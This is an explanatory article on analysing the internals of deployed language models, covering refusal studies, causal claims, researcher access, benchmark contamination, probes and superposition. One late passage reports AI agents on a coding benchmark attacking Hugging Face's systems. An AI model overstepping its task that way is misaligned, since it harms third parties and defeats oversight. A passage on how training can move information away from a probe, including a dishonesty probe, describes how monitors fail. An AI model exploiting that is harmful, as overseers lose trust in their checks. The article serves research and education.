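# Analysing the internal workings of particular deployed language models

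## What it means to analyse one deployed model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers use a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers in the model until its predictions are good, so nobody writes the rules it uses to make them. Mechanistic interpretability, a name coined by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, is the field that tries to work out what the quantities inside a model represent and which steps lead from a question to an answer.

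Early work in the field often used very small models that researchers had built for the purpose. Analysing a particular model that people use, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4 or Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, is narrower because the findings have to be true of that model, not just of language models in general or of a small research model.

### From tokens to a prediction

Most language models in use are transformers, a type of neural network, but the evidence for this varies by developer. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), Google has documented that its Gemini models are transformers, Anthropic's research papers imply that Claude is too, and OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

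Take the input "The Eiffel Tower is in". The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks each token up in a table that holds a long list of numbers for it. This list, the embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs, so it contains nothing about the neighbouring words. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part calculates an update and adds it to the list. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts the whole operation in one line:

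h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the list of numbers for one token after layer l, a(l) is the attention update and f(l) is the MLP update. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and every token has its own. In a standard transformer, layers can pass information to later layers only through the residual stream, so layer 3 can affect layer 20 only by changing it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. This is why so many studies measure or alter the residual stream at one chosen layer and token.

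The attention part consists of attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head assigns shares that add up to one to that token and all earlier ones. It uses these shares to mix information from those tokens' streams into the current token's stream. Beckmann and Queloz use the word "bank" as an example. Its embedding may fit a financial institution, but attention heads can bring in information from "water", "mud" and "fish" earlier in the text, making the stream fit a riverbank instead.

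The MLP handles each token position separately and contains the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and applies a function that keeps large values roughly unchanged and sets small ones to zero or near zero. The results go back into the stream.

After the last layer, a final step turns the stream at the last token into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software then either picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the calculation again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

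The weights are the numbers set by training, and they are the same for every user; Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion of them. The activations are the numbers the model computes for each input, including the residual stream and the outputs of the neurons. Most of the relevant studies record or change activations. Single neurons rarely stand for a single concept, so researchers often look instead for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations. They sometimes find these using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features.

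### What belongs to a deployed model

A deployed model is a specific trained version of a language model that people outside the research team use, either through a service or by downloading its weights. The weights are the main thing that defines it. Pretraining, a long phase of next-token prediction on general text, shapes them first. Developers then adjust the weights of chat models in several further rounds of training, which teach the models, among other things, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

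What a user sees depends on more than the model's weights. A chat template wraps the user's message in special markers. The operator of a service usually adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that comes before the conversation, and may run filters that block certain inputs or outputs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gave harmful requests to three chat models with and without the template markers that follow the user's message. Without those markers, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 Chat 7B (from Meta), from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 Instruct 7B, and from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 Instruct 8B, even though the weights were the same. A statement such as "Llama 3 refuses harmful requests" is therefore incomplete without a description of the prompt format.

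Filters can cause the opposite problem by hiding what the weights would produce without them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards around a released model can obscure the upper limit of its abilities from outside testers.

A finding about one version of a model may also not hold for the next, because new training produces new weights and can move a function to a different place. Zhao and colleagues found strong signals of refusal from the early layers on in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only from the later layers on in Llama 2. Knowing where these signals first appear in Llama 2 would therefore not show where they first appear in its successor. Other findings change less with retraining. When the same team retrained models to accept harmful requests, the internal signal of harmfulness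 barely changed. It is hard to tell in advance which findings will hold. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to keep access to a model after an update has replaced it, so that they can repeat a test on the same model.

### Three questions about the same behaviour

*What can the model do?* The refusal rates above answer a question of this kind. The researchers sent in requests, collected the replies and counted the ones that contained stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". They needed nothing from inside the model for this. (The count is of phrases, so a reply that declines in unusual words would slip through.)

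For the same three models, Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and again at the last marker of the template. They found a difference that counting refusals could not have revealed. The activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the request's last token, but mainly by whether the model refused at the last marker.

*Why did training produce that?* The evidence has to come from training itself. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes an experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues removed duplicate passages from the training data and trained models again. Attacks that extract private text then succeeded much less often, so repetition in the data was a cause of the memorisation. The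 experiment doesn't show which layers or neurons hold the memorised text.

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Training rewards good next-token prediction, which a model may achieve through either a simple word-counting trick or an elaborate internal procedure.

### Three strengths of claim

Claims about what happens inside a model can differ greatly in strength. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this ladder to research on language models, using refusal as their running example. Let x be the prompt, h some part of the activations, and y the outcome, with y = 1 if the model refuses and y = 0 if it complies.

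An **association** claim is that p(y|h) differs from p(y), meaning that the activations h help to predict refusal y. Suppose a model refuses half the prompts in a collection, but nine in ten of those for which a certain activation in one layer is high. Then the activation carries information about refusal, and a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal or that the model uses the information, because some earlier quantity could be causing both the activation and the refusal.

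Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so in an ordinary collection of prompts, an activation that tracks harmfulness will also predict refusal very well. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues used exceptions to this pattern, namely harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones, then checked which average the exceptions were closer to. At the last token of the request, harmful prompts were closer to the refused harmful average even when the model went on to comply. Without the exceptions, a study could easily have reported that position as the site of refusal.

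In an intervention, the researcher sets the activations to a chosen value h' during a run and compares p(y|do(h := h')) with p(y). The "do" means that the researcher set the value, whereas p(y|h) describes runs in which the value occurred on its own. If the refusal rate changes, the researcher can conclude that changing these activations changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result does not show that they are *the* refusal mechanism, because another route through the network might produce the same effect. It also does not cover jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that nobody tried.

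An intervention can succeed without showing what the altered quantity represents. Zhao and colleagues calculated one direction in the activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding either direction to the activations of a harmless request could make the model refuse, so this test did not distinguish them. A second task did, because the two interpretations predicted different results. The team appended a question to harmless requests, such as whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the model normally replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the reply to something like "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction tended to leave it as "No".

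The last kind of claim, the **counterfactual**, concerns a single run. Suppose a model received the prompt x₀ and complied with a harmful request. Given everything that happened in that run, would its answer y have been a refusal if the activations h had been h'? Following Pearl, Joshi and colleagues infer the background conditions of the actual run, make the change, and calculate the outcome with those conditions held fixed. A good answer supports a claim about that run but does not by itself support claims about other prompts.

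The random draw that picks each token is a background condition that is easy to overlook. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) make it explicit in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Their method adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and takes the token with the highest total, which gives the usual softmax probabilities. Suppose a model has two possible first words, "Sure" with logit 2 and "Sorry" with logit 1, so it opens with "Sure" 73% of the time. If an intervention swaps the two logits, a fresh run will open with "Sorry" 73% of the time. But if the original answer opened with "Sure", the random number for "Sure" was probably the larger one, and with the same random numbers held fixed, the probability of "Sorry" after the swap is only 63%. If the original answer opened with "Sorry", that probability is 100%.

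The average effect of an intervention and its effect on one answer are different quantities. The second also depends on the sampling procedure, because two procedures can give the same probabilities before and after every intervention but different results for what a given answer would have been. In experiments on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, Ravfogel and colleagues compared individual texts with their counterfactual versions and found that common interventions had side effects, including changes to unrelated text after an edit aimed at gender.

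If the software always picks the most likely token, or if someone logged the random draws, rerunning the prompt with one activation changed gives a definite result for that run. Interpreting the change is harder. Copying in activations from another prompt alters everything those activations carry, so the claim "it would have refused if it had registered the request as harmful" needs an argument that the copy altered whether the model registered harm and little else. Joshi and colleagues conclude that most counterfactual statements in the field are intervention results phrased as counterfactuals. In their pilot count, roughly half of all claims could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports.

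Some researchers doubt that such strictness is worth the effort. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that the field should pick measurable tasks connected to a practical goal and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. That seems right for many purposes, since a monitor that catches harmful requests is useful regardless of what it is detecting. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of prompts carries over to another only if the method relies on something both sets share, and whether it does is again a causal question.

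### What access each kind of study needs

A researcher's access to a model determines which of these claims they can test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four levels of access. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access covers the weights and everything computed from them, and allows the researcher to retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including its training data.

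| Aim of the study | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Measure how often a model refuses | Inputs and outputs |
| Test whether activations predict refusal | Activations for chosen prompts |
| Test whether changing activations changes refusal | The weights, or an interface that lets outsiders alter activations during a run |
| Establish what one past answer would have been | The same, plus the exact prompt, the system prompt and the sampling procedure |
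| Explain why training produced the behaviour | Training data and records, and ideally the means to train again |

The labels white-box, grey-box and black-box are not quite standard. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box access" to mean the logs, system prompts and tool records that a company holds when it runs somebody else's model, and includes training data in white-box access. Listing what a team had access to is safer than relying on the label.

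Researchers can do every study in the table except the last on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, provided the run in question took place on their own machine. The weights alone do not show what system prompt or filters a company uses when it offers the same model in its own service, and developers often release weights without the training data. With a closed-weight model, only the developer holds the weights. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes the most powerful models as reachable only through queries, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) most third-party evaluations have black-box access. Developers can also give outsiders what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which lets them run analyses on the developer's machines through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. Without such access, outsiders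 can measure how often a closed-weight model refuses, but only the developer's staff can examine what happens inside it when it does.

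## Why demonstrations of ability came before analysis

A company that releases a new language model usually publishes the model's test scores on the same day. An explanation of how the model arrives at its answers comes much later, if at all. Restricted access explains much of this delay. Developers also keep their training data secret and replace their models quickly, analysing a model's internals is slow, and researchers have little professional reason to study the models that the public uses.

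### A demonstration needs only outputs

A researcher who wants to show that a language model can prove a certain theorem needs only one correct proof. A mathematician can check the proof, so it doesn't matter which version of the model wrote it, what other software helped, or whether the model would succeed again. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call such a result an existence proof in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, and they consider closed models sufficient for it.

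They are stricter about other aims. They think measuring how well a closed model performs, or comparing it with another model, is possible only in principle, because the researcher would have to know which version answered and what else the service contains. They rule out closed models for studying internal mechanisms and consider open weights only sometimes enough.

Closed services usually withhold the model's full output probabilities as well as its activations, which limits even tests that need only the probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues use a sentence about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would work as a filling, but water would not. Researchers who can see token probabilities can check whether the model assigns "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is another word, while those who can see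 only text learn just the first choice.

Asking the model which filling is better turns a measurement of prediction into a question-answering task, which tends to favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Asking the model to state its own probabilities doesn't work either, because the stated figures may not match the calculated ones. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early systems, that gave users the full set of output probabilities. They know of none that gives users its internal states.

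Besides a system prompt and filters, a service may include web search, a hidden reasoning stage or a calculator. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which access to a calculator improved a model's arithmetic. If a closed service gets a long multiplication right, an outsider cannot tell whether the model or a calculator produced the answer. The outsider can still show that the service can multiply, but can't start to explain how the model multiplies without knowing which one it was.

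Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers often justify interpretability by the dangers of the most powerful models, but often cannot get those models' weights.

### What equal scores leave open

Lack of access would matter less if outputs were enough to work out the mechanism. They are not, and simple addition shows why. Take three programs:

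- A lookup table stores the answer to every sum of two two-digit numbers in base ten.
- A base-ten adder works column by column and carries whenever a column reaches ten.
- An any-base adder works the same way but carries at whatever base the question specifies. In base nine, for instance, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine.

| Program | 27 + 35 in base ten | 4,827 + 3,596 in base ten | 27 + 35 in base nine |
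|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 62 (right) | No stored answer | 62 (wrong) |
| Base-ten adder | 62 (right) | 8,423 (right) | 62 (wrong) |
| Any-base adder | 62 (right) | 8,423 (right) | 63 (right) |

In the last column, 7 + 5 is one nine with three left over, so the any-base adder writes 3 and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.

All three programs correctly answer every two-digit sum in base ten, so more questions of that sort would not distinguish them. The lookup table fails on longer sums. Both the lookup table and the base-ten adder fail on base-nine sums, although the adder has a real method of adding. Failure on altered sums therefore shows that a system lacks a general method, but not that it memorised its answers.

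The tester also has to choose the altered questions carefully. The sum 23 + 45 is 68 in both base nine and base ten, because neither column adds up to nine or more. Of the 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit base-nine numbers, 1,260 have the same written answer in base ten, so a program that always added in base ten would score about 24% on a random selection.

Even a perfect score on every possible question would not show how a model gets its answers. A model that converts to base ten could turn the base-nine numbers 27 and 35 into 25 and 32, add them to get 57, and turn 57 back into 63. Its answers would always match those of a model that adds directly in any base. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to look inside the model for the intermediate values 25, 32 and 57.

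A team led by Zhaofeng Wu, a doctoral student at MIT, tested language models on familiar tasks with a condition changed in each. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024) names GPT-4 and Claude as examples of these models. Addition used bases other than ten, and chess problems began with some pieces in slightly different starting positions. Other tasks covered musical chord fingering, spatial reasoning, logic and code evaluation.

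The models did well on the usual versions and much worse on the altered ones. In the chess task, they judged whether moves were legal. From the altered positions, they did no better than random guessing (about 50%), though a human player could still do the task with enough time. The MIT researchers conclude that much of the performance on the usual versions probably came from overfitting or memorisation.

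The drop is good evidence against a general ability to add or to apply the rules of chess. It is weaker evidence of memorisation, since a model that had learned a sound method for base ten alone would show the same drop. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, more cautiously interpret failures on altered tasks as a sign that a model relies on a narrow heuristic that does not transfer to new contexts. That description fits both the lookup table and the base-ten adder. They connect this reliance to shortcut learning, a well-known weakness of earlier models such as Google's BERT, in which a model learns accidental correlations in its training data and fails when these no longer hold.

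Models have improved a great deal since Wu's team ran its tests. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores about 159. We shouldn't assume that GPT-5.5 Pro fails where GPT-4 did, but its higher score doesn't show that it adds by a general method, for the reasons above. To find out, someone would have to run altered tasks again, preferably with new alterations, because the original ones are public and may have entered later training data.

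### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

Whether an altered question is unfamiliar depends on what was in the model's training text. If that text included thousands of base-nine exercises, the model could pass a base-nine test largely from memory. Outsiders can't check the training text of most closed models.

Rogers and Luccioni examine five common claims about large language models: that they are robust, that they achieve the best results in their field, that scale explains most of their performance, that they are general-purpose technologies, and that they have emergent properties. They object that researchers repeat these claims without the necessary qualifications, not that the claims are false. Several of the qualifications are needed because the training data is unknown.

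One of their examples is the bar exam, which lawyers in the United States take before they can practise. GPT-4 drew wide press coverage for a score on a simulated exam that would have put it in the top 10% of test takers. Critics soon questioned how the evaluators had calculated the result and raised the possibility that exam material had been in the training data. Such leaks are common, and a shared record of them, the LM Contamination Index, had 375 entries when Rogers and Luccioni wrote. OpenAI had described in its report on GPT-3 how hard it was to keep test questions out of the training text.

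They also cite a study in which GPT models scored higher on older tests than on newer ones, which they take as a strong sign that leaks had inflated earlier results. That is plausible, since older tests have had more time to spread across the internet. But the newer tests may also have been harder, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from scores alone.

Missing data also limit explanations of why models improved. Developers of many of the best-known models increased the number of weights and the amount of training text at the same time, and often changed other design details. Rogers and Luccioni conclude that nobody can say which of these changes improved performance most. Scores can show that a new model is better than the old one, but attributing the improvement to size would require comparing models that differ in little besides size.

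Even with open weights, a researcher can record every activation behind an answer and still not know whether the question was in the training text. A few model families, including Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, come with their training data, training code and intermediate versions saved during training, so researchers can trace an ability back to the text that produced it. But the large commercial chat services use other models, so a finding about OLMo's training is only weak evidence of how ChatGPT acquired the same ability.

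### Models change faster than researchers can study them

None of these restrictions apply to developers, because they hold the weights and data of their own models. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that every company that builds the most capable models now has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing. But these teams also have to keep up with the release of new models.

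GPT-4 held first place on the capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to an Epoch AI analysis announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) in early July 2026, no model has led for as long since. OpenAI's o1 came closest, with a little over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from the news site The Decoder, reports from the same analysis that the lead had changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

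Seven weeks is very little time for a research project. Wu's study of altered tasks needed no access to activations, and a first version was circulating in 2023, but Claude 3 Opus had already overtaken GPT-4 by the time the team presented the work at a conference in June 2024. The 2025 study of refusal by Zhao and colleagues still included Llama 2 alongside its successor.

These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because many people may go on using a model for months or years after it loses first place. The turnover at the top measures how soon a study stops being about the strongest model, which affects how much attention the study gets. It does not determine whether researchers can still run the model, which for closed models is up to the developer.

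Michaelov and colleagues describe several ways a closed model can change while researchers are studying it. OpenAI offered three dated versions of GPT-4o, and the default version could change with each release. Services may also adapt to a user's past conversations, or change a filter or another component without notice. When researchers asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime, performance differed by up to 60% between versions with the same name.

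A change in a model's test scores is hard to interpret from its outputs alone. If most of the numbers in a test are prime, a model that switches from habitually answering "yes" to habitually answering "no" will seem to have lost an ability it never had. The scores would be the same if the model had really lost the ability to test for primes. Analysing activations in both versions of GPT-3.5 might show which explanation is right, but neither version is still in service. The original GPT-3 models are also out of service, so nobody can now repeat the published work on them.

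Researchers can save a fixed copy of an open-weight model. Results from that copy may still vary slightly with the hardware, software version and numerical precision, so a careful study reports these too. But findings about the saved copy may not hold for the model's next version. Michaelov and colleagues note that even extra training data from similar sources can abruptly and unpredictably change a model's internal state.

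### Size and labour

A model's size is a problem even when a team has full access and the model stays the same. At two bytes per weight, the 32 billion weights of Qwen3-32B take up 64 gigabytes. PaLM, a 2022 Google model with 540 billion weights, would need more than 1,000 gigabytes. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that running an open-weight model can require substantial computing resources and expertise, while commercial chat services are easy to use and often free.

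A model also produces a large number of activations. If it has 64 layers and each token's residual stream holds 5,000 numbers, a 300-token answer produces 64 × 5,000 × 300 = 96 million numbers in the residual streams alone. Finding out what these numbers represent is much harder than storing them.

Finding out which components matter takes many more runs. If each of the 64 layers has 64 attention heads, the model has 4,096 heads. A researcher who switches them off one at a time, to see whether a single prediction changes, needs 4,096 runs. Some heads may matter only in combination, because one can take over when another is missing, and there are about 8.4 million pairs. Researchers use approximations to avoid running every combination, but then they also have to check the approximations. (The work would shrink considerably if most single neurons were readable on their own, as some researchers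 claim.)

Many studies deal with this by making the task smaller. Orgad and colleagues note that much mechanistic work on language models studies how a model predicts a single token, whereas people use these models to write answers of many tokens. Much of it also uses small models. They consider such setups useful as controlled tests, but warn that the findings may not carry over to realistic use. A circuit, or set of components, that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" may play only a minor part when the model writes a page about the tower, where each sentence depends on the ones before it.

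These methods also require people to understand the model's internals and learn dedicated software libraries. Orgad and colleagues report that people outside the field rarely adopt them, especially when simpler options exist. The results can also be hard to use. A developer trying to fix a fault gains little from learning that "layers 7 and 9 interact together", Orgad and colleagues' example of what current methods deliver.

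### What the field rewards

Developers sell competing products, so they have good reason to demonstrate ability by publishing high scores, and to keep quiet about how they built their models. Michaelov and colleagues observe that as reported performance has risen, information about the systems has become scarcer.

Orgad and colleagues want interpretability research to be judged by its actionability, which they define as how far its findings guide decisions outside interpretability, such as what to change in a model's training or when to trust its answers. They say the field's current incentives do little to encourage this. A paper can be accepted for a new method with no application, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Someone who can publish a new method after testing it on a small model has little to gain from months of work on a large one.

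They also think the field lacks a clear signal of success. In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat earlier ones on a benchmark, or standard test. Image recognition moved from small pictures of handwritten digits to large collections of photographs, and researchers could see at each stage whether they were making progress. Interpretability has no equivalent, so although a paper may offer a convincing explanation of a model's behaviour, researchers have no accepted way to tell whether it is better than the previous one.

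As evidence, Orgad and colleagues cite a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, a major machine learning conference, where at least one reviewer flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as insufficiently actionable. The share might be higher in the field at large, since people submitting to this workshop had more reason than most to address actionability. But one critical reviewer was enough for a paper to count, which may inflate the figure. The figure also doesn't show how many papers studied models in public use, since a study of either a small model or Claude may or may not have practical value.

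An earlier analysis by Mosbach and colleagues, which Orgad and colleagues also cite, found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas. Few of the citations are for a paper's effect on how someone trained, designed or evaluated a model.

Poor incentives may not be the only reason for this. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared ways of steering a model's behaviour and found that careful prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) often worked better than interpretability methods. Engineers may therefore ignore interpretability because other tools work better. Orgad and colleagues accept that many areas lack decisive evidence for their field's methods, and they want researchers to routinely compare their results with these simpler alternatives.

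David Bau, an interpretability researcher, defends curiosity-driven work, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues also say that exploratory work is still necessary, but in their checklist they ask researchers to test their methods in realistic settings, including on large models and on data that nobody constructed for the experiment. If reviewers applied that standard, authors would have a stronger reason to study models like those in public use.

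### Whether the gap is widening

Horvitz and West argued in a June 2026 editorial in *Science* that the gap between what language models can do and what researchers understand about them is widening. The pace of releases and the experience of people who examine models for a living give this view some support. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to the goals its developers intended. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing in September 2026 that auditing alignment "is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up will take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

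Others reply that openly released models are narrowing the gap with the leading closed ones. According to Epoch AI, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average difference on its capabilities index was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Researchers can therefore examine models that are not far behind the best. Their equipment has also improved. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, then the largest open set of interpretability tools. Publicly funded computing services in the United States and Europe also let researchers read the internal states of open-weight models without buying the hardware.

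This is a good argument about open-weight models, but it doesn't carry over easily to closed ones. Four months is more than twice the median stay at the top of the index, so by the time an open-weight model catches up with a leader, another model has usually replaced that leader. And an open-weight model that matches a closed one on the index may still produce its answers differently, just as the lookup table and the base-ten adder agree on every two-digit sum. Researchers who take apart the open-weight model can only guess whether the closed one works the same way until someone with access checks.

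The other hope is that AI systems will take over much of the labour. Investigators have already tried this out of necessity. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators faced so much evidence that, in their words, they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". The evidence included the attacking agents' written reasoning, and a person can check a claim about that by reading the passage in question. An unreliable agent's claim about activations, such as a report that it has found a circuit, is much harder to check.

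Automation could also speed up the development of new models, so it will narrow the gap only if it speeds up analysis more than development. It also does not give outsiders more access to closed models.

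## Observing activations: probes, neurons and learned features

Researchers who can see a model's activations usually start by recording them. They can train a classifier to predict a chosen property from the activations, work out what makes a single neuron fire, or train a second network to find features without specifying them in advance. Because researchers don't intervene in the model's run, the results support only claims about association. Many also looked weaker once researchers ran the same analyses on untrained networks.

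### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input and predicts a property that the researcher has already labelled. Suppose a team wants to know whether layer 20 of a chat model registers that a text is about cats. The team collects 1,000 passages about cats and 1,000 about other things, runs each through the model, and saves the residual stream at the last token. It trains the probe on 1,600 of the passages and measures its accuracy on the other 400. A linear probe, the most common kind, calculates

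p(cat | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the saved list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and w·h means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Training sets w and b. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the further the activations lie along it, the closer the predicted probability is to 1.

Researchers can also find a direction by averaging activations. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains this with an imaginary model of three neurons. The researcher averages the activations for many texts about cats, gets [0.8, 0, 0.35], and treats the line from zero to that point as the cat direction. A new text's activations of [0.4, 0.1, 0.2] lie in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Activations of [0, 0.9, 0.1] score 0.04.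 Researchers usually subtract the average for other texts first, because otherwise the direction also includes whatever all texts have in common.

Probes became popular through studies of BERT, which Google released in 2018 and soon used in its search engine. Google had trained it mainly to fill in missing words. In 2019, Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that parts of speech could be read from BERT's earlier layers, while information about which phrases refer to the same person or thing appeared in later ones, the same order in which traditional language software handles these tasks. Hewitt and Manning found that they could transform BERT's activations so that the distances between words roughly matched their distances in a grammatical tree. These results suggested that BERT had learned a good deal of grammar without being explicitly taught it.

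### Why a readable property may be unused

A probe is itself trained, so its accuracy may come more from its own training than from the model's. For example, the word "dog" is nearly always a noun. Even if the activations encode only which word is present, a probe can still score well on parts of speech by memorising each word's usual one.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this, called a control task. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model can't have learned the labels, because they didn't exist when it was trained, so any success comes from the probe memorising them. Hewitt and Liang subtract the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity. If one probe scores 97%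 on parts of speech and 93% on the random labels, its selectivity is 4 points. If another scores 96% and 70%, its selectivity is 26 points, which makes it better evidence about the model despite its slightly lower accuracy on parts of speech. In their experiments, probes with an extra layer often did well on both tasks.

An untrained network is another useful comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false findings in the field, cites studies in which probes recovered information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings. Words that differed in the input still differed after random processing, and the probes could use those differences.

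A probe can pass both checks and still find something the model never uses. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on tasks where a property such as verb tense made no difference to the right answer, and probes could still detect it in the activations. This is unsurprising because nothing forces later layers to remove information from the residual stream once it stops being useful.

Probes also depend on the examples used to build them. Astral Codex Ten points out that a model may represent cats as pets, as animals in biology and as metaphors in different directions, so a probe built from texts about pets could miss the others. The problem is more serious if developers train the model to keep its activations away from the direction the probe detects. Information about cats still helps the model predict text, so training may move it somewhere the probe does not cover. The probe would then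 detect fewer thoughts about cats, even though the model used the information as much as before. The same would apply to a probe for dishonesty, so a probe is more trustworthy when developers have not used it to train the model.

### Labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL

A probe can only find properties that somebody thought to label. Inspecting neurons one by one avoids this limit, but even an old model has far too many for people to inspect by hand. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total.

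In 2023, an OpenAI team that included Nick Cammarata used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons. The team showed GPT-4 passages of text with one neuron's activation at each token and asked for a short explanation of what made the neuron fire. Because a good explanation should lead to good predictions, the team then gave GPT-4 the explanation and other passages, without the activations, and asked it to predict the activation at each token.

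One way to score the predictions is by the share of variance they capture. Say a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 4, which average 3. The squared distances from the average add up to 9 + 9 + 25 + 1 = 44. If the explanation leads to predictions of 0, 2, 6 and 6, the squared errors add up to 0 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, so the predictions capture 1 − 12/44, or about 73%, of the variance.

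According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, GPT-4's explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. We can't tell from this score alone how much of the failure was due to the neurons, because GPT-4 may have written poor explanations, or the neurons' meanings may have been too complicated for a short explanation. Many people nonetheless saw the result as evidence that neurons are mostly unreadable.

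### Several concepts in one neuron

Researchers had already found that many neurons fire on apparently unrelated things, which they call polysemanticity. This was a popular explanation for why neurons might be hard to read. One neuron in an image-recognition model responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, Anthropic found one that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

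According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens when a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. It can represent each concept as a direction that involves several neurons, with the directions overlapping slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with five concepts that share two neurons.

If the two neurons can take negative values, five directions, A to E, can be spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When only A is active, at strength 1, a reading along A gives 1, while readings along its neighbours B and E give 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. Readings along C and D are negative. A cut-off at 0.5 therefore picks out the right concept.

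The cut-off can fail when two concepts are active together. If A and C are both active, the reading along each is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the reading along B, which lies between them, is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The cut-off then detects B, which is absent, and misses A and C. The arrangement therefore works only if most concepts are inactive most of the time. This is a reasonable assumption about language, since a typical sentence has nothing to do with cats, bridges or base-nine arithmetic.

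Polysemanticity can occur without superposition. Suppose a model has two neurons and only two concepts, and it represents "cat" by making both neurons positive and "car" by making the first positive and the second negative. Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. A better choice of directions would separate the concepts perfectly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues for keeping this distinction, which also matters in the argument over Cammarata's essay.

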